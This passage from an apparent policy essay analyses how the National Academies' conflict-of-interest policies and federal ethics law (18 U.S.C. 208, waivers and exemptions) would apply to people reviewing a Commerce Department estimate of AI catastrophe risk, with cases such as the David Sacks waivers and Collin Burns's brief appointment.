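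The Commerce Department could defend using either the 2003 or the 2021 version of the Academies' policy today, since an agency may adapt the policy as well as adopt it. The footnotes favor 2003, but OMB also refers agencies to the Academies' "prevailing practices", which favors the current 2021 policy. In practice, the department would probably start with NOAA's form, which the department already has, and so end up with the 2003 rules. It would do better to combine the five-year disclosure rule and the clear list of relationships from 2021 with the 2003 guidelines on studies used in regulation, which the 2021 text lacks. If the department hired the Academies to convene a committee and review the estimate, the 2021 policy would apply in full.

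The rules fit awkwardly in either case, because they were made for people who write reports, and OMB applied them to people who comment on drafts. Goozner and Maudlin found in 2006 that the Academies did not check their own report reviewers for individual conflicts, on the ground that reviewers lack the final say. The Academies' current page, *Composition and Balance, Conflicts of Interest, and Independence*, lists policies for committees that write findings, plan workshops or oversee the institution, but none for reviewers. The Commerce Department's reviewers would not have the final say either, so a developer could argue for a looser adaptation. But OMB knew it was writing about reviewers when it chose the committee rules.

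### Whether an estimate affects a developer's finances

Under the 2021 policy, a developer's engineer has a conflict only if the reviewers' work could affect the company "directly and predictably". The policy does not define either word. An official risk estimate of 1 to 8 percent would not by itself cost any company money, so on the narrowest reading, nearly everyone at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could review it without a financial conflict.

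The first argument for that reading is that several steps separate a reviewer's comment from any effect on a company's finances. The staff would have to change the estimate in response, and the department would then have to propose a rule, consider public comments, issue a final version and defend it in court. A reviewer controls none of these steps. The direction of the effect is also uncertain, since a rule that imposed the same fixed cost on every developer would hurt the smallest ones most and might leave the largest better off.

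The Academies have sometimes taken a similar view. Their 2003 guidelines treat many general scientific studies as too broad to involve specific financial interests, and allow an aerospace company employee to help plan space missions in a broad study. In 2005 they chose Richard Hynes of MIT to chair a committee on guidelines for stem cell research, although he sat on a scientific board at the biotechnology company Genentech. Goozner and Maudlin report that the staff said the bioethical questions at issue would have "no differential on industry".

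But the 2003 guidelines treat studies for use in regulation separately. The Academies ask which interests would be directly affected if the report "were to provide the basis for regulatory action or inaction". Whoever checks for conflicts must therefore assume that the agency acts on the report, which answers most of the argument about intervening steps. The test also covers inaction, as when a low estimate persuades the department to abandon its rule. The Academies' example is a study of proposed changes to biotechnology regulation, in which a company's employees and significant shareholders would have conflicts.

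A shareholder still has a reason to care about the result when the direction of its effect is uncertain, though she may have to work out which result suits her.

The Academies' handling of a study on wasted drugs supports the broader reading. Congress had asked the Academies whether the government should recover money it spent on medicine that doctors discarded because the vials were too large. Although the committee could only give advice, the Academies declared that two of its 14 members had conflicts, including one who worked for a drug company. An estimate supporting a planned rule bears on a developer's revenue at least as directly as a report advising Congress bears on a drug company's.

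The Bulletin requires agencies to examine a reviewer's financial ties when an assessment is "relevant to specific regulations". OMB's introduction calls more broadly for scrutiny when the information is "likely to be relevant to regulatory policy", which could apply before anyone has drafted a rule. In both places, the duty is only to examine the ties. For highly influential assessments, OMB's explanation instructs agencies to "consider barring" people with conflicts. A department that examined an engineer's ties and judged them too remote to matter could claim to have complied.

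In the test case, the argument for finding a conflict is much stronger because the department already plans a rule that would apply to a small number of identifiable companies. If the department's AI testing center instead published the same range in a general report on AI, with no rule under consideration, an engineer's employment might count only as a possible source of bias. A department could abuse this distinction by having its estimate reviewed as general research in March and proposing a rule based on it in September. Before choosing reviewers, the department should ask every office concerned whether a rule is under consideration and keep the answers on file.

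### Six possible reviewers

The table shows how both versions apply to six people, assuming the estimate could directly and predictably affect frontier developers. It omits the exception for unavoidable conflicts.

| Reviewer | Conflict under the 2021 policy? | Conflict under the 2003 rules for regulatory studies? |
|---|---|---|
| Staff researcher at a frontier developer | Yes, even without shares | Yes |
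| Former employee with $400,000 of vested shares | Yes, until she sells them | Yes, if the holding is significant |
| Consultant on a current contract to attack a developer's models and find weaknesses ("red-teaming") | Yes, whatever the fee | Yes, if the work is directly related to the subject of the rule |
| Unpaid adviser to a developer | No, but she must disclose the role | Depends on whether the role gives her an interest the rule could affect |
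| Employee who left four years ago and owns no shares | No, but she must disclose the job | No |
| Holder of a broad index fund | No | Probably not |

The staff researcher is the easiest case, though he could change his status quickly. If he resigned on Friday and owned no shares, he would have only a relevant relationship on Monday. Similarly, Ya-Chen Tina Shih, a professor at a cancer center in Texas who served on the drug-waste committee, finished paid work for the drug company AstraZeneca ten days before the Academies asked if she was interested in serving. She said later that an ongoing relationship should have disqualified her. Any rule based on current ties will produce cases like this, where it is hard to see why a few days should matter so much.

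Vested shares are harder to give up than a job. A former employee of a private company may have to wait for the company to arrange a sale, and she can't resolve the conflict until then. The value of the shares may also be uncertain. If she holds 100 shares that investors last bought at $140 each, her holding is below the $15,000 floor, but a new funding round at $160 would put it above. Even after she sells, her former job would still count as a relevant relationship if she left within the last five years.

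If the red-team consultant works through a testing firm, the department needs to look at the firm as well as its client. A firm that sells safety tests might profit from a rule requiring developers to buy them, which would give her a conflict even if no developer had ever paid her directly. The amount she earns makes no difference under the 2021 policy. If a confidentiality agreement prevents her from naming the client, the department cannot check her answer and should choose someone else.

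Whether someone with an unpaid role at a developer may serve as a reviewer depends on the role. An unpaid member of the company's safety advisory board may serve if she discloses the position, but an unpaid director may not. The adviser would also have a conflict if the company had given her share options worth $20,000. The department should ask advisers what they have received, because someone with options but no salary may honestly describe herself as unpaid.

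An employee who left an AI developer four years ago may be the kind of reviewer the department wants most, because she has worked inside the company and no longer depends on it. However, her knowledge may be dated. In another year, the policy would no longer require her to disclose the job, even if she had co-founded the company.

If a professor has $500,000 in an index fund that holds 7 percent of its assets in one company with a frontier AI business, her indirect stake in that company is $35,000, more than twice the floor for shares she owns directly. Exempting diversified funds is still sensible, because a fall in that one company's share price would barely affect her savings, and excluding everyone with a pension fund would leave almost no reviewers. The policy does not define "diversified", but these reasons do not apply to a fund that invests only in AI companies, which concentrates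 its holder's money in the companies that the rule would regulate.

### When a conflict is unavoidable

The Academies may appoint someone with a conflict if they have been unable to find an available person without one who has the specific expertise and experience required. They must disclose the conflict when they form the committee, post it on their website and record it in the committee's report. The National Academies' *Making Medicines Affordable* (2018), for instance, has an appendix for these disclosures.

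The test for an unavoidable conflict changed in 2021. Under the 2003 policy, a conflict might be unavoidable if the person's qualifications were "particularly valuable" and everyone comparable also had a conflict. The newer test is based on what the committee requires, which is a stricter standard. But it also mentions availability, so the institution can also meet the test when better candidates are busy.

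The Federal Advisory Committee Act, which governs committees that advise the federal government, has a matching clause. A federal appeals court ruled in January 1997 that the act covered the Academies, and that December Congress added a section specific to them. The section requires the Academies to make their "best efforts" to ensure that no committee member has a relevant conflict, unless they determine that the conflict is unavoidable and disclose it promptly and publicly. Agencies may not use the advice of a committee that the Academies appointed in breach of these requirements.

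This clause would apply if the Commerce Department hired the Academies to review its estimate, but it does not bind the department when it chooses outside reviewers itself. For those reviewers, OMB cites the clause only as evidence that some conflicts are unavoidable, and leaves disclosure optional. If the department adopted the exception in the Academies' policy without the policy's disclosure rules, it could use reviewers with conflicts of interest without disclosing those conflicts.

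In the earlier illustration, 40 qualified people remained after an elicitation. If 70 percent of them worked for developers or held their shares, 12 would have no conflict. If half of those declined, six would be left, which is enough for a panel. The department could then claim an unavoidable conflict in the review of an AI catastrophe estimate only if these six lacked some expertise that the review required.

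Who qualifies therefore depends largely on how the department describes the expertise it needs. If it asks for someone who understands the testing of AI models, academics and staff at federal research centers could qualify. If it asks for someone with current knowledge of how a developer tests an unreleased model for dangerous abilities, only that developer's employees may qualify. Both descriptions could be reasonable, but the second would let the department create grounds for the exception through the job description itself. The charge to reviewers should determine which description the department uses. For example, reviewers asked whether the staff combined the experts' answers correctly do not need access to an unreleased model.

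Former employees make the exception harder to justify. A researcher who recently left a developer and sold her shares still has up-to-date inside knowledge but no current conflict. Before appointing a current employee, the department would have to show that it had looked for such people and found none available. I would want a list of the people it approached, the dates, and the reasons they gave for declining. Refusals of an unpaid review offered at two weeks' notice would be very weak evidence that no former employee was available.

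Recusal, or stepping aside from part of the work, offers only limited help. The 2003 policy has a special procedure for panels that judge many grant applications, under which members with conflicts can serve but must leave the room for the applications that concern them. This may be useful when the pool of experts is unusually small, but it works when the decisions are separate. Nearly every part of the Commerce draft bears on the same range, so an OpenAI engineer who sat out the discussion of OpenAI would still help decide whether 8 percent was too high.

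The department could also let a developer's staff present evidence to the panel without serving on it. Reviewers would get facts that outsiders lack and still make the judgment themselves, but presenters' conflicts may go undisclosed. The drug-waste committee drew heavily on a presentation by a Harvard professor who chaired a program partly funded by drug companies, and the committee's report did not mention that connection. The Academies' conflict policy does not apply to presenters, so the department should require the same disclosure from them as from reviewers.

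### Criticism of the Academies' practice

Critics mainly complain that the Academies define conflicts too narrowly and tell the public too little about their committee members. Goozner and Maudlin, writing for the Center for Science in the Public Interest, a health advocacy group, examined 320 members of 21 committees and found that at least 56, or 18 percent, had direct conflicts. They counted any relevant financial tie from the previous five years, which was stricter than the Academies' rule. The figure also may not be typical of Academies committees, because they did not choose the committees at random and most dealt with regulatory questions about health or the environment, where such ties are probably more common.

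Staff at the Academies did not investigate candidates' backgrounds and relied on what the candidates disclosed. One scientist on a panel about the rocket-fuel chemical perchlorate had to resign after it emerged that he had co-written a report for the Defense Department's contractors. The Academies had earlier said that his work for the industry was over. An AI panel would face the same problem, because consulting contracts and private shareholdings seldom appear in public records.

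The National Academies began revising their conflict-of-interest rules in 2017, after a published study alleged undisclosed conflicts on their committee on genetically engineered crops. The Academies had called the study "unfair and disingenuous" because it judged committee members by a standard other than the Academies' own. Taylor reported in *National Academies Revise Conflict of Interest Policy* that they decided to print conflicts in their reports and to reconsider their dollar thresholds and treatment of past ties. When a medical journal criticized a committee on opioid prescribing, the Academies replied in their *Statement on British Medical Journal Article* (2019) that all the committee's members complied with the policy. They added that people with current conflicts served only in rare circumstances, when nobody else had the expertise.

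The committee's drug-waste report, which in February 2021 advised against trying to recover the money, revived the dispute. *At Least Half of Panel Advising Congress on Drug Policy* (2021), by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight, found that at least seven of the 14 members, besides the two whose conflicts the Academies had disclosed, had past or current ties to drug companies that the report left out. One of the seven, the economist and physician Anupam Jena, was charging $875 an hour as an expert witness for the drug company Merck while he served on the committee.

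KFF Health News' *National Academies' Report Took Pharma-Friendly Stance After Millions in Gifts From Drugmakers* had reported earlier that the National Academies had received at least $10 million from major drug companies since 2015. The Academies answered that federal money paid for the study and that the two members the news service had examined had no current conflicts during it. They told POGO that the committee had an appropriate balance of expertise. Jena said that he had disclosed all his financial relationships to the Academies and that none of his consulting concerned drug waste.

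None of this proves that the ties changed the committee's advice, which its chair said was unanimous. POGO disclosed an interest of its own at the end of its article, grants from a funder that supports making medicines affordable. But the critics were objecting to the Academies' rules, and the Academies' reply dealt with whether they had followed them.

The 2021 policy would have changed some of the outcomes. Under the 2003 version, Jena's testimony counted as a conflict only if the lawsuit was directly related to the committee's subject. The suit concerned an alleged scheme to delay generic competition. Under the 2021 version, current work as an expert witness for an affected company is a conflict whatever the case is about. Merck sold drugs of the kind under study, so the Academies would apparently have had to exclude Jena or declare the conflict unavoidable. Shih could still have served,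 with her recent consulting disclosed. POGO asked the Academies how the new policy would have applied to the committee and got no answer.

The new policy did not satisfy POGO, which made 11 recommendations in an open letter to the Academies' president. Several would matter a great deal for AI. POGO wanted to abolish the $15,000 floor because a member could hold just under that amount in any number of affected companies. Someone with $14,000 in each of eight AI developers would hold $112,000 in the industry and have no conflict under the policy. The department could close this gap by adding each reviewer's holdings together, and it would probably lose few reviewers by doing so.

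POGO also objected to the words "directly and predictably". It proposed to cover every interest that could influence a member, influence how the public sees her objectivity, or be affected by the committee's work. For the Commerce estimate, that standard would end the argument about intervening steps. But it would give the department very little guidance on which interests to exclude, because almost any connection to the technology industry could influence public perceptions.

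POGO's most drastic recommendation was to disqualify anyone who had had a problematic relationship in the previous ten years, unless the Academies publicly justified an exception. Its reason was that former consultants may hope to be hired again, as may AI researchers who move between universities and companies. But a ten-year bar would exclude researchers who left a developer four years ago as well as those who left last spring. That would rule out most of the people who know a developer from the inside but don't currently depend on it, so the department would need the exception for unavoidable conflicts far more often.

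Requiring disclosure to cover more years would not shrink the pool in the same way. POGO asked the Academies to publish ten years of each nominee's relationships when they announce the nominees and open the 20-day public comment period. The Academies usually publish only a short biography at that point. The Commerce Department could do this for its own candidates under either version of the policy. A former colleague who knew of an undisclosed contract could then report it before the review began.

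## Reviewers who become government employees

The Commerce Department could also appoint an outside expert to a temporary federal position to review the draft. Federal ethics law, rather than the National Academies policy, would then apply to any shares the expert owns, and breaking the central part of that law is a crime.

### How a reviewer becomes a federal employee

The Office of Government Ethics, which writes the ethics regulations for the executive branch, describes a special government employee as someone who performs temporary duties, with or without pay, for no more than 130 days in any 365-day period (*Interpretation, Exemptions and Waiver Guidance Concerning 18 U.S.C. 208*, 2009). An expert who donates her time can therefore still be a federal employee. A two-week review is far below the limit.

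Reviewers who become government employees usually do so by joining a panel. OMB lets an agency collect separate reports from individual reviewers or set up a panel that writes one report. If the Commerce Department forms a panel of outsiders and asks for its collective advice, the Federal Advisory Committee Act generally applies, and agencies normally appoint the expert members of such committees as special government employees. If the department instead asks six professors for separate letters, it does not create a committee and normally does not appoint them. Reviewers whom a contractor recruits and supervises are usually not federal employees either.

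An advisory committee can include representatives, who speak for an outside group such as an industry or a consumer organization. The government does not expect impartial advice from them and generally does not treat them as employees. But an industry representative on a medical devices panel at the Food and Drug Administration can be a special government employee. An exemption lets her discuss a company's product even if she works for a competitor and owns its stock, but she cannot vote. A representative would be a poor choice for the Commerce review, because a peer reviewer should give her own judgment.

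The department can therefore largely decide which rules apply by choosing the format of the review. Six people might make the same criticisms in separate letters or in a joint report, but normally only the joint report would expose them to prosecution over a conflict of interest. Letters are also quicker to arrange, but panel members can challenge one another, which is useful when the draft consists mostly of judgment.

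### What the criminal statute prohibits

Section 208 of title 18, in the U.S. Code's *Crimes and Criminal Procedure*, prohibits an executive branch employee from participating "personally and substantially" in a particular matter in which, to his knowledge, he has a financial interest. It covers special government employees as well as permanent staff. The interests of the following count as if they were his own:

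- his spouse or minor child
- his general partner in a business
- an organization that he serves as an officer, director, trustee, general partner or employee
- any person or organization with whom he is negotiating for a job, or has an arrangement about one

The statute covers an OpenAI researcher who owns no shares, because it counts OpenAI's interest as his. It also covers a professor who has begun negotiating for a job at Anthropic, a situation that the National Academies' 2021 policy does not list. In other respects the statute is narrower than that policy. It does not mention domestic partners or a consultant's clients, although it counts a consultant's own fees if the matter could affect them.

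A spouse's job does not automatically give a government employee a disqualifying interest. The Office of Government Ethics gives the example of a Justice Department attorney working on a case against a company that employs his wife. She earns a salary, owns no stock and receives no bonus tied to profits, and nothing suggests that the case will affect her job. The attorney has no disqualifying interest, but he must still consider whether people would question his impartiality.

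"Personally" means directly, and includes supervising someone else's work on the matter. "Substantially" means that the employee's involvement is significant, even if it does not decide the outcome. In another of the Office's examples, a personnel specialist who owns $20,000 of stock in a company under investigation may tell the investigators how many staff they can hire, because that is peripheral. A peer reviewer could not argue that their work is peripheral. The statute specifically includes giving advice, and even a statistician who checked only how the Commerce staff combined the experts' answers would be advising on a choice that could move the estimate by several percentage points.

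Section 216 sets the maximum penalty at one year in prison, or five years for a willful violation, and also allows fines and civil penalties. Prosecutors seldom use section 208. TRAC's *Acts affecting a personal financial interest*, a page from a service that tracks federal enforcement, listed two prosecutions for fiscal year 2026 as of August. Even so, the possible penalties may worry a professor who has volunteered for two weeks' work.

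### Whether the estimate is a particular matter

Section 208 would not apply to the review if the estimate were a matter of broad policy. The section covers only a "particular matter", which the regulation limits to deliberation, decisions or action focused on specific persons or on "a discrete and identifiable class of persons". A rule that applies only to meat-packing companies qualifies, but a change in safety rules for every employer in the country does not, because it concerns a large and diverse group.

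A developer's lawyer could argue that the Commerce estimate is closer to the second example. It concerns harm to the whole population, and officials could use it in defense planning, insurance or education as well as in a rule on developers. It imposes no legal duty on any company. The regulation also treats the advice of the President's economic advisers on growth and stability as too general to be a particular matter, though that advice can benefit some companies far more than others. Under their charge, the reviewers are also not to advise on policy.

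The opposing argument starts from the department's plan to use the estimate in a rule on frontier developers. There are fewer frontier developers than meat packers, and they are easy to list by name. In the Office's example from health policy, a bill to reform the whole system is not a particular matter, but a section limiting prescription drug prices becomes one when officials consider it or write regulations to implement it. Reviewing the evidence for a rule is part of considering the rule. This holds even if officials make the policy choice, because the statute covers advice as well as decisions.

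I find the argument for a particular matter stronger in this case because the rule is already planned. In the Office's example of a military invasion, general discussion of how the United States should respond to an attack on an ally is too diffuse to be a particular matter, but discussion of whether to close a particular pipeline is one. This supports making the answer depend on timing. By the same reasoning, a general CAISI report published with no rule under consideration would probably fall outside section 208. A special government employee could then review it while holding $5 million in developer shares, although the department could still decline to appoint her.

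The effect on the reviewer's interest must also be "direct and predictable". The Academies use almost the same phrase without defining it, but the federal regulation defines both words. An effect is direct if a close causal link connects a decision in the matter to the financial interest, even if the effect comes later, but not if the chain of causes is attenuated or depends on events that are speculative or unrelated to the matter. An effect is predictable if there is a real possibility of gain or loss, whatever the amount.

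The answer here depends on how the department defines the matter. If the matter is the estimate alone, several uncertain steps separate it from a developer's revenue. If it is the whole rulemaking, a rule that imposes testing costs on developers affects them directly. The test concerns the effect of the matter as a whole, so the reviewer is not exempt just because her own comments changed little. The department should get a written opinion from its ethics lawyers before appointing anyone, since the reviewer would bear the criminal risk if the department is wrong.

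### Exemptions for small holdings and for employment

The Office of Government Ethics has exempted interests that it considers too small or too remote to matter. A rule for a whole class of companies is a "matter of general applicability", for which the following limits apply to the combined holdings of the employee, her spouse and her minor children.

| Holding | Limit for a rule on frontier developers |
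|---|---|
| Publicly traded shares in one affected company | $25,000 |
| Publicly traded shares in all affected companies together | $50,000 |
| Funds that concentrate on the affected industry | $50,000 in total |
| Diversified mutual funds | No limit |
| Unlisted shares | No exemption |

The limits are lower when the matter, such as a contract or an investigation, involves specific parties. An employee can then own up to $15,000 of publicly traded shares in the parties. If the matter would also affect other companies, her shares in all of the affected companies can total up to $25,000. The Office of Government Ethics raised the first of these limits from $5,000 to $15,000 in March 2002 (*Exemption Amendments Under 18 U.S.C. 208(b)(2)*, 2002). The $15,000 limit was still in the Code of Federal Regulations in June 2026, and the other limits also appear to be unchanged.

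The Academies leave open what counts as a diversified fund, but the regulation defines it as one with no stated policy of concentrating on an industry, a business or a single foreign country. A fund that invests only in AI companies does not qualify, so a reviewer with $60,000 in one would need a waiver or have to sell some of her holding.

A separate exemption covers employment. It lets a special government employee on an advisory committee take part in a matter of general applicability that affects her regular employer, provided that the employer is affected only as part of a class. The Office's example is a chemist at a drug company who helps write standards for AIDS vaccine trials while her company is developing such a vaccine. On that reasoning, an OpenAI researcher who owned no shares could sit on the Commerce Department's panel without a waiver. But the 2021 Academies policy would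 treat him as having a conflict if he wrote an individual letter as an outside reviewer.

The small number of frontier developers weakens his claim to the exemption. In a related exemption for academics on leave, the Office applies the same test to a research grant program open to every university. It finds a distinct effect on one university because only two or three are likely to win. A rule that imposed the same duties on ten developers might affect OpenAI only as one of a class, but a rule written to cover only the three largest might have a distinct effect on it.

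The employment exemption also does not cover stock. In the Office's example, an engineer who works for a defense contractor and owns $20,000 of its shares needs a waiver or a separate exemption for the shares before he can advise on missile designs his employer could build. Frontier developers commonly pay research staff partly in equity, so few of their employees could rely on the employment exemption alone.

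### $20,000 of Microsoft and $20,000 of Anthropic

Suppose two professors join the panel. One owns $20,000 of Microsoft shares, the other owns $20,000 of Anthropic shares, and neither has any other interest in AI. Microsoft has agreed to let CAISI test its models, as reported in Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, so the planned rule would probably affect both companies.

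The first professor can serve because Microsoft is listed on Nasdaq and her $20,000 holding is below the $25,000 limit for one company. If her husband owned another $6,000 of Microsoft, or if the share price rose by more than 25 percent during the review, she would have to sell the excess, get a waiver or stop work. Even with her current holding, she would have to stay out of a contract or an investigation in which Microsoft was a party, because the holding is above $15,000.

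The professor with the Anthropic shares cannot use the exemption, because it covers only publicly traded securities. Ordinary shares qualify only if the company has registered them with the Securities and Exchange Commission and they trade on a recognized exchange. Anthropic was still unlisted in July 2026, judging by the headline of The Information's *Anthropic Considers Unusual Plan for Employee Stock Sales After It Goes Public*, and neither it nor OpenAI appears to have listed by early October. Without the exemption, even a $200 stake would disqualify her. If she reviewed the draft as an outsider, the Academies' $15,000 minimum would allow her a small stake in a listed or unlisted company, but not her current $20,000 stake.

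The stricter treatment of unlisted shares makes some sense, because they have no daily market price and an employee might pass a limit without knowing it. But it is still odd to treat Anthropic and Microsoft holdings of equal value differently, because a rule on frontier models could change Anthropic's value far more than Microsoft's or, depending on its terms, hardly change either.

She may also have difficulty selling her shares. Creative Collaboration's *Anthropic named eight firms selling its shares illegally* (2026) reports that Anthropic published a warning about platforms selling its shares without authorization, then cut the list from eight to four after alarming investors. A shareholder who arranges a private sale needs to know whether Anthropic will recognize it.

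If Anthropic listed its shares before the panel began work, her $20,000 would immediately fall within the exemption. A former employee with $400,000 of shares would still be far above the limit, but she could sell them on the market once any restrictions on early sales by insiders ended. The department should therefore check whether each company is listed when it appoints a reviewer and again before the panel meets.

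### Recent employers

An expert who has left a developer and sold her shares usually has no financial interest under section 208, but a separate impartiality rule, 5 CFR 2635.502, may still apply. According to the 2025 text on govinfo, an employee has a "covered relationship" with anyone she has worked for in the last year, including as a consultant or contractor. The rule also covers members of her household and the employers of her spouse, parents and children.

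Under the Office of Government Ethics' *Personal and business relationships*, a reviewer who becomes a government employee should stay out of a matter if a covered person or company is a party, or represents one, and a reasonable person who knew the facts would question her impartiality. She can take part if she tells the agency's ethics official about the problem and receives authorization. Breaking this rule can lead to discipline but is not in itself a crime, because the rule is part of the civil standards of conduct.

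The one-year period applies only to matters involving specific parties, so it does not cover an estimate that supports a rule for all frontier developers. A researcher who left OpenAI in March could join the review of such an estimate in December without authorization under this provision, but she would need authorization until the following March to help CAISI negotiate a testing agreement with OpenAI. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Appearances of Bias* (2020) gives a two-year period for political appointees, but that may no longer be current.

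The department could ask for more than the minimum. It could publish the researcher's former job next to her name, as the Academies would.

### The two waivers

When no exemption applies, the official who appoints an employee can waive the prohibition in two ways. The official must issue either waiver in writing before the employee does any work on the matter.

A waiver under subsection (b)(1) is available to any employee. She must fully disclose the interest, and the official must find it "not so substantial" that it is likely to affect the integrity of her services. The official may consider the size of the interest, its share of her total assets and how much discretion she would have. Under the regulation, statements about her good character have no bearing on the decision. For a professor with $2 million in assets, $20,000 of Anthropic shares is 1 percent of her wealth, and a waiver would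 be easy to defend. A waiver would be harder to defend for a young researcher with $60,000 in assets, because the same shares would be a third of her wealth.

A waiver under subsection (b)(3) is available only to special government employees on advisory committees. The official reviews the employee's financial disclosure report and certifies that the need for her services outweighs the potential for a conflict. He does not have to find that the interest is small. Under the regulation, he may consider how unusual her qualifications are and how hard it would be to find someone similar without a conflict. Both considerations resemble the Academies' test for an unavoidable conflict, but neither is a requirement for this waiver. The department could grant one to someone with $400,000 of developer shares even if a less distinguished expert with no shares was available.

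Before granting either waiver, officials must consult the Office of Government Ethics when practicable, and they must send the office a copy of any waiver they grant. Anyone can request the waiver from the agency, which may withhold information exempt under freedom of information law. But people can't request a waiver they don't know about, so the Commerce Department could print each one in an appendix to the reviewers' report.

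### The waivers for David Sacks

The best-known recent waivers in this field went to David Sacks, a venture capitalist who became President Trump's special adviser on AI and cryptocurrency. He was an unpaid special government employee and kept working in private industry. He received two waivers in March 2025, as reported in *Silicon Valley’s Man in the White House Is Benefiting Himself* (2025), a New York Times investigation. According to the waivers, he had sold or was selling most of his crypto and AI assets, and the remainder was too small to influence his work. The Times found that his hundreds of investments in technology companies set him apart from other special government employees.

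The March 5 memo on cryptocurrency waived any conflict in "particular matters of general applicability concerning the digital asset industry", as The Lever's *Trump Issues Ethics Waiver for His AI Crypto Czar* reported. The White House counsel evidently thought that policy for a whole industry could be a particular matter, since otherwise Sacks would have needed no waiver for it. The same reasoning could cover the Commerce estimate, since frontier AI has far fewer companies than the digital asset industry. The memo is not a binding interpretation, though, and a careful lawyer might grant a waiver just to remove doubt.

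The counsel relied on subsection (b)(1), which requires a finding about how substantial the interest is. A letter to the Office of Government Ethics, posted on the Senate Banking Committee's website, objected that outsiders could not verify the waiver's factual claims because Sacks's financial disclosure report was not public. Readers can learn little from a percentage without seeing the total or the list of assets. The President had fired the Office's director a month before the March 5 memo.

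In September 2025, Democratic members of Congress and Senator Bernie Sanders asked Sacks how many days he had served. They suspected that he had passed the 130-day limit, which they considered especially important because of the scale of his conflicts, according to *Warren, Stansbury, Members of Congress Launch Investigation* (2025), published by Senator Elizabeth Warren's office. *US Crypto Czar Steps Down, Transitions to Broader Advisory Role* (McDonald, 2026) reported that he left the post in March 2026, saying he had reached the limit, and became co-chair of the President's science council. The limit counts days of service within a year, so a part-time adviser can stay in the post for much longer than 130 calendar days.

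Sacks helped make policy and did not review scientific documents. A Commerce reviewer would have far less influence, which counts in favor of a waiver under the regulation. But the department should avoid a waiver that covers every matter affecting the AI industry, because the reviewer needs permission to comment on only one document. It should also publish the value of the shares, at least in ranges, and the percentage of the reviewer's assets they make up.

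### Collin Burns and CAISI

In April 2026, the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, to direct CAISI. He started on a Monday, and the White House pushed him out that Thursday, according to Slashdot's *White House Pushed Out New AI Official After Just Four Days* (2026), which summarizes a Washington Post report based on anonymous sources. Those sources said that officials were concerned about his work for Anthropic, a company in a bitter dispute with the administration. He had reportedly given up Anthropic equity to take the job, though the accounts by Axios and The Daily Signal do not mention this.

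The department described events differently. It told The Daily Signal that it had selected another scientist, Chris Fall, while Burns was still joining the agency (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*). An official thanked Burns for his willingness to serve and said the department had decided to move in a different direction. The two accounts differ on whether Burns had begun the job and who made the decision, but not on the result.

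Neither section 208 nor the impartiality rule required his removal. Disposing of all his Anthropic shares would have ended his financial interest in them. His recent employment was a more practical difficulty, because CAISI has a testing agreement with Anthropic. During his first year, he would have needed authorization to work on the agreement or had to leave it to a deputy. That would have been awkward for a director, but much less so for someone reviewing a single document.

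The anonymous account suggests that officials objected to the company he came from rather than to any money he still had in it. Ethics rules don't protect an appointee from that objection. An expert deciding whether to sell shares for a government job may reasonably worry about losing the job within a week, since she may not be able to buy the shares back.

### Whether divestment rules keep experts away

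*Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* (Mahmood 2026) is a paper from the America First Policy Institute, which supports the administration. Mahmood argues that AI experts hesitate to join the government because they would lose private income and have to sell most of their equity in technology companies. Low federal pay increases the loss. He puts the pay ceiling at $195,200 in 2025 for ordinary federal staff and $250,600 for senior executives, while the median software engineer in the AI industry earns more than $500,000.

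His evidence on pay is better than his evidence on divestment. For divestment he cites the regulation, which shows that the obstacle exists but not how many people turned down a job because of it. He also reports that the U.S. Tech Force, a new program for technical staff, drew more than 35,000 expressions of interest in its first month. This shows considerable willingness to work for the government, but it is weak evidence about the few people who understand frontier models well enough to judge a catastrophe estimate.

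The law does not usually require government employees to sell their shares. An employee can step aside from matters that affect her shares, and an agency can order a sale only in certain circumstances, such as a substantial conflict with her duties. Stepping aside is practical for a permanent official if few of her tasks concern AI developers, but not for a reviewer appointed only to read one document about them. Without an exemption or a waiver, that reviewer must sell her shares or decline the review.

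A former employee who sold $2 million of unlisted shares to do two weeks of reading might owe tax on a large gain and miss any later rise in the company's value. When an agency directs permanent employees to sell, they can sometimes defer the tax, but Congress excluded special government employees from that relief. Many sensible people would decline to serve. If everyone with recent experience inside a developer declined, the panel could miss errors that an insider would notice at once.

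Mahmood proposes a part-time "Tech Force Reserve" whose members would serve as special government employees for up to 130 days a year without leaving their private jobs. This would solve the problem of lost income and interrupted careers, but section 208 applies to special government employees too, so reservists with large equity holdings would still need waivers to work on any particular matter that affected their employers. Those most useful on frontier AI would need waivers most often.

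The argument against loosening the rules is that people who judge whether a technology is dangerous should not lose a fortune if they conclude that it is. A commenter made this point under *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, a post by a researcher who was leaving a grant-making foundation to join Anthropic. The commenter said that avoiding such a stake was one of the most basic precautions for someone whose job included evaluating Anthropic's model. The researcher had written that he would try to remain financially comfortable even if his equity lost value, but he recognized "some ongoing risk of distorting incentives". A reviewer of the Commerce estimate would be in a similar position, since a higher estimate could support a stricter rule.

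Some experts have also given up equity without being legally required to. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 over his fears about AI, two months before his shares would have vested. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he said in Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026). If he had no other holdings in the industry, he could join the department's panel without an exemption or a waiver. One resignation does not show that others would do the same, and people who leave because they fear catastrophe are not a random sample of a developer's staff. A panel that got its inside knowledge only from them could lean toward higher risk estimates.

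The argument for flexibility is stronger when the government hires permanent staff for CAISI, who need detailed knowledge of unreleased models every week. For a single review, the department can hear from shareholders as witnesses and leave the judgment to others. I would reserve (b)(1) waivers for small stakes that an expert cannot sell in time, such as the professor's $20,000 of Anthropic shares, and refuse them for holdings that would change a reviewer's life if the company succeeded.

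## Research money from companies and foundations

A professor who owns no AI shares and has no consulting clients may still depend on a frontier developer to pay her students. The National Academies policy is less strict about research funding than about personal pay. If Google gives her a $500 consulting contract, she has a conflict of interest, but if it gives her a $2 million research grant, she may not, and she may not have to disclose the grant.

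### When research support is a conflict

Under the 2021 policy, current research support creates a conflict only if the funder has a financial interest that the committee's work could directly and predictably affect. A grant of any size from a charity with no such interest is not a conflict. Even when the funder has such an interest, the National Academies exempt support "awarded on the basis of merit" that leaves the recipient free to conduct the research and publish the results as she sees fit.

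The reasoning resembles OMB's on competitive federal grants. A funder that cannot steer the work or suppress the results has less influence over the researcher. But the Academies don't define merit or restrictions, and they don't require outside scientists to choose the grant recipients. They also ignore the prospect of renewal. A professor whose Google grant ends next June may well think about the next one while she reviews an estimate that Google dislikes.

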